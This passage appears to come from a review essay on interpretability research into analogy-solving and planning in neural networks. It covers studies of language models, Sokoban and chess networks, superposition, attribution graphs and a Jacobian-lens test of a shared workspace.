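Lee and colleagues examined models as they solved analogies like the one about *1984* and George Orwell. They took pairs from AnalogyKB, a large collection of related entities, and discarded relations that allow several answers ("interested in") or change over time ("head of state"). They made 50,000 analogies from the remaining pairs, then removed any that a model lacked the facts to solve or could complete without the full first pair.

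This left between 1,733 and 2,600 items for each of three models. Although the models could recall the relevant facts, they got between 43 and 57 per cent of these items wrong. These error rates aren't a fair measure of how well the models solve analogies in general, because the filter against shortcuts mostly removes items a model would have got right. But they do show that recalling who wrote both books isn't enough to solve the analogy. Lee and colleagues then took 500 correct and 500 incorrect items for each model.

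They first used attention knockout to stop the last "to" from attending to one earlier position at a time, across a band of layers covering a fifth of the network. They repeated this with the band at different depths. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" had a large effect, mainly in the middle-to-upper layers, and the effect of "Jane Austen" appeared in slightly earlier layers. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference.

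The model still needs "Persuasion" to identify the relation as "author of". Attention has probably carried the relevant information from "Persuasion" to "Jane Austen" by then, and the knockout doesn't block that transfer.

Blocking "as" in the early-to-middle layers also often changed the answer on items that a model had got wrong. Lee and colleagues counted any change in the text, including a change from one wrong answer to another, so the result shows that "as" influenced the wrong answers but doesn't show that the model would have been right without it.

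### Having the model describe its activations

Lee and colleagues used Patchscopes to find out what these positions contain. To test for a relation, they copied the vector at "Jane Austen" into a second prompt for the same model. This prompt gives three examples, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", and ends with "Persuasion is to x", where the copied vector replaces x. If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present. They used a different prompt to get a general description of the entity, which they accepted if it mentioned something closely linked with Jane Austen in Wikipedia.

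The models could describe the entities whether or not they had solved the analogy, but they named the relation much less often when they had got it wrong. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models fail when relational information is missing from these positions.

However, the second prompt may supply some of the information it is meant to reveal. It includes the title *Persuasion*, so a model that identifies Jane Austen from the copied vector could infer "author of" while processing the prompt. The prompt for the vector at "1984" even includes the right answer, George Orwell. This leaves the difference between correct and incorrect cases to be explained, but some vectors could identify the book more clearly than others. A useful control would copy the vector for "1984" from a sentence without an analogy. If the model produced "author of" just as often, the relation need not have come from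 the first pair.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In its tests, Patchscopes did no better than a model with no access to the activations being described.

### Finding a relation and applying it

A model can fail at an analogy because it doesn't find the relation in the first pair, or because it finds the relation but doesn't apply it to the third term. To tell these apart, Lee and colleagues took analogies a model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one from an analogy it had solved. For example, they might replace *Persuasion* and Jane Austen with another book and author. The model would still have to get from *1984* to Orwell. They used only three relations: "author of", "composer of" and "official language of".

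If the new pair helped, the model probably had trouble extracting the relation from the old one. For the items that still failed, the researchers copied the vector at the second entity into the position of "as" to help the relation reach the rest of the sentence.

| | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors repaired by a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| Remaining errors repaired by the patch | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
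| All errors repaired | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

The percentages in the second row are shares of the errors left after the first step. Out of 1,000 errors by Gemma-7B, the new pair would repair 384, and the patch would repair 38.1 per cent of the remaining 616, or about 235.

The first row is fairly good evidence that finding the relation isn't the only difficulty. Most errors remained even when the model was given a pair from which it had extracted the relation before. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually have little trouble applying a relation once they have found it.

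The figures for the patch are weaker evidence because Lee and colleagues tried every combination of a layer to copy from and a layer to copy into, and reported the best. Gemma-7B has 28 layers, which makes 784 combinations. If every combination had a true repair rate of 30 per cent and was tested on 200 errors, and the results were independent, the best of the 784 would repair around 40 per cent by chance alone. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the real exaggeration is probably smaller, but 38.1 per cent is still likely to be too high for new items. The researchers could have chosen the layers using half of the errors and tested them on the other half.

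It is also unclear why the patch works. It worked best when copying from the early or middle layers of the second entity into the early layers of "as". Patching between very early layers is almost the same as typing "Jane Austen" in place of "as", so that replacement would be an obvious comparison. Another would be inserting an unrelated vector, because "as" influences the wrong answers and overwriting it with almost anything might help.

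### Aligning two stories

For stories, Lee and colleagues used 360 questions in which a model must choose which of two candidate stories is analogous to a source story. The wrong candidate, or distractor, shares many nouns with the source, while the right one shares few. They gave each model every question twice, swapping the order of the candidates, and the model had to choose correctly both times. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and always choosing the first option would score zero. The three models, in versions trained to follow instructions, scored between 42 and 61 per cent.

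To see whether the models match the parts of two stories, Lee and colleagues defined the Mutual Alignment Score. At a given layer, it compares every token vector in the source with every token vector in a candidate. Two tokens are a mutual best match if each is more similar to the other than to any other token in the other's story. For stories of $m$ and $n$ tokens,

$$\text{MAS} = \frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\min(m, n)}$$

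Suppose the source is about water filling a house and the candidate is about air entering the lungs. (Lee and colleagues show an example in which "water" matches "air" and "house" matches "lungs", but these similarities are invented.)

| | air | enters | lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **water** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **fills** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **house** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

"Water" and "air" are most similar to each other, so they are a mutual best match, as are "house" and "lungs". "Fills" is most similar to "lungs", but "lungs" is more similar to "house", so "fills" has no match. The score is two out of three, or 0.67.

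When the models chose correctly, the right story had a higher score than the distractor, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. When they chose wrongly, the distractor had the higher score in most layers.

Lee and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish a source paired with its analogous story from the same source paired with its distractor. In layers 20 to 30, the probes had a mean accuracy of 82.9 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. However, the distractors are the stories that share nouns with the source, so a probe might do just as well by detecting shared words and classifying pairs with few of them as analogous, without representing any relation. Testing a classifier that only counts shared nouns would show how much of the probes' accuracy word overlap could explain.

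### Does matching tokens amount to structure-mapping?

The alignment scores are better evidence than the probe, because shared nouns should raise the distractor's score. If the right story still scores higher, the token vectors must reflect something other than the words themselves.

That might be Gentner's relational structure. Mutual best matches pair tokens one to one, as people do when they align two situations, but a structural match also has to respect who does what to whom. Given "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", a solver who follows the structure pairs the dog in the first sentence with the cat in the second, because both are chasing. If the vectors mostly reflect the words, dog is matched with dog and cat with cat, and the score is a perfect 1.

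In the middle layers, the vectors might also reflect the animals' roles, in which case the score could pick out the structural match. This is plausible because McCoy and colleagues found they could describe language models' activations in terms of roles. Researchers could test it by swapping the roles in one story and checking whether the matches change.

Parallel wording, the clue Lewis and Mitchell noticed in the mule problem, could also raise the score if the analogous stories in this set share it. Lee and colleagues didn't alter the alignment to see whether the model's choice changed, so the alignment could be a by-product of processing similar sentences. For now, the score shows a kind of matching that structure-mapping would produce, but simpler processes could too.

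### One relation in several formats

If a model represents "opposite" as a concept, the representation should stay the same when the examples are in French or in a multiple-choice question. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, express this as

$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $t$ is any change that preserves the relation, and $f$ gives the network's representation.

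The function vectors of two Llama 3.1 models didn't meet this condition. Vectors for opposites were similar in English and French, but vectors from multiple-choice prompts formed a separate group, in which those for opposites and categories (such as "table: furniture") were much alike. Function vectors do distinguish relations within the open-ended format, so they seem to represent something like "opposites in this question format".

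Opiełka and colleagues then looked for attention heads with more consistent outputs. For each head, they calculated how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if prompts with the same relation gave similar outputs, whatever the format, and prompts with different relations didn't. They added up the outputs of the three highest-scoring heads and called the result a concept vector.

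Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The researchers chose the attention heads used to compute these vectors for their consistency, so some similarity was guaranteed, but the result shows that such heads exist.

### Do concept vectors drive the answers?

A follow-up suggests that the heads that best represent a relation across formats are mostly not the ones that matter most for the answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested seven relations in four models. In every model, the five heads that best represented the relations across formats were all different from the five that patching identified as most important for the answer. Even when each list was extended to 100 heads in Llama-3.1 70B, only six heads were on both. Patching from one format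 into another might have favoured the heads that were consistent across formats, but it still didn't place any of them in the top five.

Adding either kind of vector to the residual stream can change a model's answer. In one test, the prompt mixes examples of opposites with translations from English to French, then gives "salty". Without intervention, Llama-3.1 70B tends to translate and gives "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added a vector taken from examples of opposites in each format.

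| Format of the examples | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French | The beginnings of French words for "sweet" (+31 and +27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector carried over the language or layout of its examples, while the concept vector pushed the model towards the same English word each time. Concept vectors from English examples could also make the model produce Spanish opposites in a Spanish prompt. They seem to make the model more likely to give an opposite, while the context determines the language.

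Concept vectors have little effect unless the relation is already in the prompt. In the earlier study, when the prompt had no examples, the 70B model answered correctly 58 per cent of the time with function vectors and 2 per cent with concept vectors. The study also found correct concept vectors in cases where the model answered wrongly. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads that concept vectors are taken from either detect a relation for other heads to act on or belong to a backup circuit.

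The successful interventions don't establish whether the model uses concept vectors without intervention. The researchers multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15 before adding them, which may have produced activations that never occur on ordinary inputs. A model can respond to an added vector that it doesn't normally use, as with a dormant pathway.

These results also affect Yang and colleagues' account of the ABA task, because their symbolic induction heads were largely the same as function-vector heads. The heads' representation of the rule carried over to new tokens, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether it carried over to multiple-choice questions.

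### Previous and next

Opiełka and colleagues found no consistent representation of "previous" or "next". They tested the two relations on familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and on rows of letters or words in which the answer stood just before or after an asterisk. No head scored above 0.16 on the scale they used to rank heads, while the best head for relations such as "opposite" scored 0.75. Their method detects only linear representations, so the model could still have a shared nonlinear one.

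The 70B model still got 98 per cent of the list items and 62 per cent of the rows right, so it didn't need a shared representation to do either task. It may well use separate methods, since recalling what follows Monday has little in common with finding a symbol on a line, even though people use the word "next" for both.

Opiełka and colleagues think the lack of a shared concept explains why models do badly on letter strings with shuffled alphabets. On "next" problems, the 70B model got 35 per cent right with the ordinary alphabet, 10 per cent with two letters out of place, and none with ten. The concept vectors for each kind of task again formed a separate group, which fits their explanation but doesn't test it. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 prompts per alphabet. Unfamiliar alphabets can't be the whole problem, since the model also got most problems wrong with the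 ordinary one. Yang and colleagues gave the same model successor problems in the ordinary alphabet, in a different prompt format, and it solved 99 per cent.

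## Game-playing networks that plan

Choosing a move in a board game is a better example of holistic reasoning than solving a word analogy, which depends on only a few words. The right move can depend on every piece on the board and on positions that won't arise until several moves later. Researchers can also check a network's moves. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that chess, unlike language, has a complete list of legal moves and strong engines that can judge any position.

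A network that seems to think ahead may only be storing a likely future, meaning that its activations contain a later move that affects the move it makes now. It may also compare alternatives, so that two or more possible futures influence the choice between them. Or it may search, producing possible futures step by step and extending or dropping each one depending on where it leads. For example, a chess player has stored a future if she remembers that a rook check usually follows a certain knight sacrifice, and is searching if she follows the check further, sees that the king escapes, and goes back to try another move.

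### Reading a plan from a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled room. The player can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an area of eight by eight squares.

Two studies examined a network design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network learns by playing. It gets a reward for each box it puts on a target, a larger one for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. It has no built-in search procedure or simulator of the game. DRC is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. It has three layers, each with 32 grids called channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of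 the board. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, either of which can be "never". Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers at one square in one layer. With five possible answers, each probe had 160 weights, which is very few for working out a route. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input barely improved them, so the network seems to store the plan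 for a square at that square.

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a corridor to a nearby target, where it would have blocked the player's way. Over the next ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more ticks, its plans came to match its later moves more closely. These changes look like search, but observing them doesn't show why the network's bad routes disappear.

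Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affect behaviour by building levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

| Route altered | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
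|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from one set to another, so some of the successes may come from just disturbing the short route. But the researchers marked only the first square of the long route. The network had to work out the rest, so it did more than follow arrows they had inserted.

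### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a probe isn't necessary. In another network of the same design, they could read the plan directly from individual channels. For example, a high value in a "box down" channel means that the player will push a box down from that square. They then examined the kernels, small grids of weights through which one channel influences another. A kernel connects each square only with its immediate neighbours and is the same everywhere on the board. (The network also feeds a summary of each whole grid into its next step.)

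The following board is invented and much simpler than a real level.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | a (box) | b | c |
| **Middle** | d | wall | wall |
| **Bottom** | e | f | g (target) |

More walls run along the right and bottom edges, and the floor above and to the left is open so that the player can get behind the box. The solution is to push the box down from a and d, then right from e and f. In idealised form, the network would find this solution as follows.

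1. Kernels that respond to the box activate "down" and "right" at a. Kernels that respond to the target activate "right" at f, since a box pushed right from there lands on g.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these beginnings by a square. "Down" spreads from a to d, and "right" spreads from a to b. Working backward from the target, "right" also spreads from f to e.
3. A turn kernel, which links channels for different directions, connects "down" at d with "right" at e, so the route from the box meets the route from the target. The other route gets to c, where the walls produce negative values.
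4. The extension kernels carry these negative values back from c to b and then to a, which erases the dead end.
5. At a, "down" and "right" suppress each other. Suppose "right" started at 0.6 and "down" at 0.5, and the negative values have since lowered "right" to 0.2. If each now loses the other's value, "down" ends at 0.3 and "right" at −0.3, so the player pushes down.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the fourth step by making the negative values at walls positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85 per cent of cases in channels for the distant future, and in 49 per cent of cases in channels for about the next ten steps.

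They also tested whether the labelled channels hold the plan. Of the network's 96 channels, they classed 59 as path channels. Erasing what these carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. Changing values in the box channels made the network take a different action 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent using probes.

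The best evidence for this account is that it predicts when the network will choose a longer route, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, shorter routes usually win because they connect first, not because the network compares lengths. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly finished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one, whose last stretch gave it a stronger activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

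The account also explains why the network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares. The plan faded before it reached the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the network solve such levels up to 25 by 25.

This is search in the sense defined above, since the network extends routes, abandons some and selects one. It compares routes crudely, because it picks the one with the strongest activation even if another is better.

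The account is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the channels, and even the labelled ones do more than their labels describe. A linear model based on the current board and the future moves had a correlation of 0.66 with the box channels and 0.51 with the player channels. They treat these figures as lower bounds because a linear model misses how plans develop. They also can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. They found the same main structures in four more networks of this design, but haven't tested other designs.

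Recurrence may be part of why this method works. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban networks of different depths. A four-layer network starts with more complete plans than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network catches up over the next few moves because it can continue an unfinished plan. Networks without recurrence have to start planning again at every move, and they do better with more layers.

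### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate program that searches through moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the part of the network that proposes moves, without the search program. This part is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It processes a position once and gives every legal move a probability. Nobody built a search into the network, but through training it learned to predict the result of an engine's search.

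Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller version of Leela could solve, to exclude easy ones, and those that Leela couldn't. That left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, so their results describe hard positions that Leela gets right and may not apply to ordinary play. The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, the opponent replies by capturing the piece that just made the first move, compared with 47 per cent of the original set.

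In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though nothing has happened on h4 yet.

To test this by patching, the researchers needed a second position to take activations from. They generated many small changes to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, and selected ones that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They wanted details that matter for looking ahead but not for simple rules of thumb. They then patched one square at a time, in one layer, and measured how much the log odds of the right move fell. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per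 cent. Apart from the changed square and the square of the first move, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to cut 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often copies information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Disabling just this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as the rook. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the square where that piece would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles, so Leela also seems to use some of the third move's consequences.

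Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the square of the third move, given the square of the first. It was right 92 per cent of the time, but only 15 per cent on an untrained copy of Leela, so it relied on what Leela had learned in training. But Leela might mark h4 as a good square for the rook whether or not White gives up the knight first. One could check this with positions where the rook move is an equally familiar threat but not part of the best continuation.

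These experiments are evidence that Leela stores information about future moves and that this information affects its current move. Jenner and colleagues say that they did not test whether Leela compares different continuations.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to later moves. Using probes and patching, Cruz found traces of the player's fifth and seventh moves, counting both sides' turns, though the seventh was faint. The results depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move and the third move went to a different square. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect. An explanation based on that head therefore covers only some of the positions in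 which Leela seems to look ahead.

Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other line. Cruz concludes that the network considers both lines.

The result suggests that the network stores both futures and that both affect its output. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all moves have to add up to one. If there are only two possible moves, with equal logits, and a patch lowers one logit by 1, the probability of the other move rises from 50 to 73 per cent even though its own logit hasn't changed. The comparison might therefore take place only in the final conversion of logits into probabilities, which every such network performs. Measuring the two logits separately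 would show whether weakening one line changes how the network rates the other.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed Leela by replacing its attention and feed-forward modules with sparse ones, which are easier to interpret. They report that Leela reasons in parallel, as the design of its output stage suggests. This is compatible with Leela evaluating several moves at once, independently of each other.

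None of these chess experiments shows Leela following a line of moves, finding a problem and going back to try another, so they don't establish that it searches. Cruz also acknowledges that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### When Leela finds the move and doesn't play it

Because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, they couldn't see what happens to look-ahead when it fails. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a version of the logit lens to every layer and found many puzzles that Leela solves in a middle layer and then gets wrong. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", almost half of which end in checkmate.

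Leela still showed signs of look-ahead. Probes found the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles, and disabling the connection in layer 12 again made the right move less likely. But 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers changed the activations in layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

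Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution. This is plausible, but the intervention isn't specific to forgotten solutions. When it was applied to a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela also solved about a third of those it had never solved in any layer, and failed 129 that it had previously got right. Weakening a preference for safety should help with puzzles in general, because so many require a sacrifice.

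The look-ahead mechanism is real and affects Leela's output. But anyone who knew only about this mechanism would expect Leela to play the right move in these positions, and would be wrong thousands of times.

### Does the board make planning easier to explain?

The Sokoban results count against Fodor's idea that the more global a process is, the harder it is to understand. Any wall on the board can change the best plan, yet a few kernels, applied at every square, explain much of how the network finds a plan. Each kernel deals only with neighbouring squares, and the network builds the plan for the whole board by applying the kernels repeatedly.

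But Sokoban is close to an ideal case for interpreting a network's plans. Every square has a fixed place in the network, so researchers knew where to look for each part of the plan. A push changes only nearby squares, and the rules are the same everywhere, so a description of one kernel covers the entire board. The board also contains everything that could be relevant. The network never has to find a useful fact in an unrelated area of knowledge, as a person does when comparing an atom with the solar system.

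The explanations of Leela, which plays chess, are much less complete than those of the Sokoban network. This may be because the rules of chess are less local, since a rook can affect a square on the far side of the board, but Leela is also a different kind of network trained in a different way. A cleaner test would train DRC on a version of Sokoban where a box pushed onto one square reappears on a distant one. If researchers could still explain most of its planning with a few kernels, local rules would matter less than they seem to.

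### Puzzles in language models

Researchers have also looked for plans in language models, which have no board to guide the search. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the game studies as "task-specific and horizon-bound" and reviews earlier attempts to predict a model's later words from its activations. Pal and colleagues could partly predict GPT-2's output four tokens ahead, but only from some layers. Wu and colleagues found little sign of this in small models and a modest amount in larger ones. Both groups decided in advance how far ahead to look. A successful probe of this kind shows at most that the model stores a likely continuation of the text.

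Taufeeque and colleagues cite work by Men and colleagues (2024) on simple block-stacking puzzles and a study of how a language model plans its rhymes. They count both as evidence that models predict future tokens, but note that such work focuses on particular mechanisms and doesn't explain the whole algorithm.

The chess experiments suggest how to test whether a model plans ahead on other problems. Suppose a model has to rearrange a stack of blocks in as few moves as possible. A researcher could change one detail that makes the third move impossible but leaves the first move looking just as good, then patch the activations at that detail into the model's run on the original problem. If the model changed its first move, the later step must have influenced that choice. To show that the model searches, the researcher would also have to find the model starting on one sequence of moves and abandoning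 that sequence after reaching a dead end.

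## Tracing computation across a whole language model

Researchers could read the Sokoban network's plans square by square, but a language model isn't laid out in squares. To follow its reasoning from question to answer, researchers need parts that mean the same thing in every context, but the meaning of a neuron or attention head often changes with context.

### Why single components mislead

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the activations instead of its own neuron. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a mention of a novel adds (0.8, 0.6) to two neurons and a mention of music adds (0.8, −0.6). The last two columns show how strongly the activations point in each feature's direction.

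| Present in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "Novel" reading | "Music" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novel | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Music | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Both | 1.6 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Neuron 1 has the same value for a novel as for music, so a researcher who disabled it and tested only sentences about novels would get the wrong idea of what it does. Neuron 2 is zero when both features are present and when neither is. Readings along the two directions separate the features, though a novel alone produces a faint reading of 0.28 for music. With only two features, the network could avoid this by making the directions perpendicular. A language model has far more features than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

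Attention heads can also serve several tasks. The heads that Yang and colleagues found for the ABA rule were largely the same ones that carry function vectors for many other tasks.

Another problem with ablation is self-repair, in which later components can partly make up for a disabled one. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that the model has to complete with a person's name. The researchers disabled three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Several later heads then changed their contributions, and two of them accounted for 39 per cent of the repair. Those two normally lower the model's score for a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they lowered it less when the promotion stopped.

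*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) looked for self-repair in individual heads of Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. If disabling a head removes a direct contribution of 1.0 to the right answer's logit, but the logit falls by only 0.3, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.7. For many heads in the later layers, the model made up some of the loss, but seldom all of it. Disabling a head can therefore cause only a small drop even if the head normally contributes a lot to the right answer's logit.

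### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* describes a way to trace a single answer through a model without relying on neurons, and applies it to an 18-layer model. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt.

1. The researchers train a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, called a transcoder. It has a large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature responds to one pattern in the residual stream and adds another.
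2. They run a prompt and record the active features. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the real block's, they add the difference back as an "error node", so that the graph still leads to the model's actual answer.
3. They hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on this prompt. Influences between features then simply add up, and the researchers can calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones and to the answer.
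4. They remove the features and links that contributed little, and group features with similar meanings.
5. They suppress or replace features in the original model to check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In an example with invented numbers, the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The logit of "8" gets 1.2 from a feature for spiders, 0.9 from a feature for counting legs, 0.8 from error nodes and 0.1 in total from forty weak features. Removing the weak features leaves a graph that a person can read. The two named features account for 2.1 of the original 3.0, or 70 per cent. Most of the rest comes from error nodes, and nobody knows what those represent.

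The graph can show that information about webs reached the end of the sentence, but because the attention patterns are fixed, it can't show why an attention head selected that information. This is a more important omission, because selecting what matters is much of the problem in holistic reasoning.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Its cases included two-step factual recall and planning a rhyme. Some of the same researchers tested both abilities again in newer models, using a different tool, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

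### The Jacobian lens

The new tool measures what an activation tends to make the model say. If a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at one layer and position, the later layers carry the change to the final layer, at that position and at all later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the matrix over token positions and a thousand prompts:

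$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual readout gives a ranked list of words. The logit lens applies the same readout without first multiplying by $J_\ell$.

Because the lens averages over contexts, it finds directions that affect a word's score consistently. Suppose one direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in every context, while another raises it by 2 in half of them and lowers it by 2 in the rest. Their average effects are 2 and 0, so the lens finds only the first. In the study, a representation is verbalizable when, across many contexts, it makes the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later, though the model may never say that word in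 the present context.

The answer to one question was "red" because the planet it referred to was Mars. The lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. A rival method, trained to predict the model's output, showed "red" from an early layer onward and mostly did not show the intermediate step.

Each layer has one such direction for every token in the vocabulary. Together, these directions can usually describe any activation, so Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of activations that are sums of a few of the directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an ordinary activation is the nearest such sum, and it never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance.

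### Two-step recall and planned rhymes

The researchers test whether a word in the J-space affects the answer by swapping its coordinate with another word's. For example, if an activation has a coordinate of 3.0 for "spider" and 0.4 for "ant", they change "spider" to 0.4 and "ant" to 3.0, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence about the animal that spins webs with "6" instead of "8". The prompt names neither animal. Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the unstated middle step produced the answer that matched the new step 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

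The direction for "spider" might already contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would simply insert a new answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answers. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that later layers still had to work out the number of legs.

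The rhyme starts with the line "The soldier marched into the night". Before the model wrote the second line, the lens already showed "fight", and the line ended in "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the swap affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In the terms used earlier for chess, the model had stored a future word that influenced the word it was writing. The experiment doesn't show that the model compared several rhymes or searched for one.

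### Testing for a shared workspace

In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that work largely in isolation, much like Fodor's modules. In this theory, a piece of information becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space plays a similar role in a language model. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

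According to the theory, people can report what is in the workspace. When the researchers prompted the model to think of a sport and swapped "soccer" for "rugby", it output "Rugby". This is unsurprising, because they had selected the directions for their effect on the model's output. The more informative experiments start from representations found without the lens. For the reporting test, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to tell them about a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. For the two-step questions, they averaged activations over several prompts that imply the same middle step, and subtracted the average over all the middle steps. They then split each representation into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped one part at a time.

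| What they swapped | Reporting a chosen item | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
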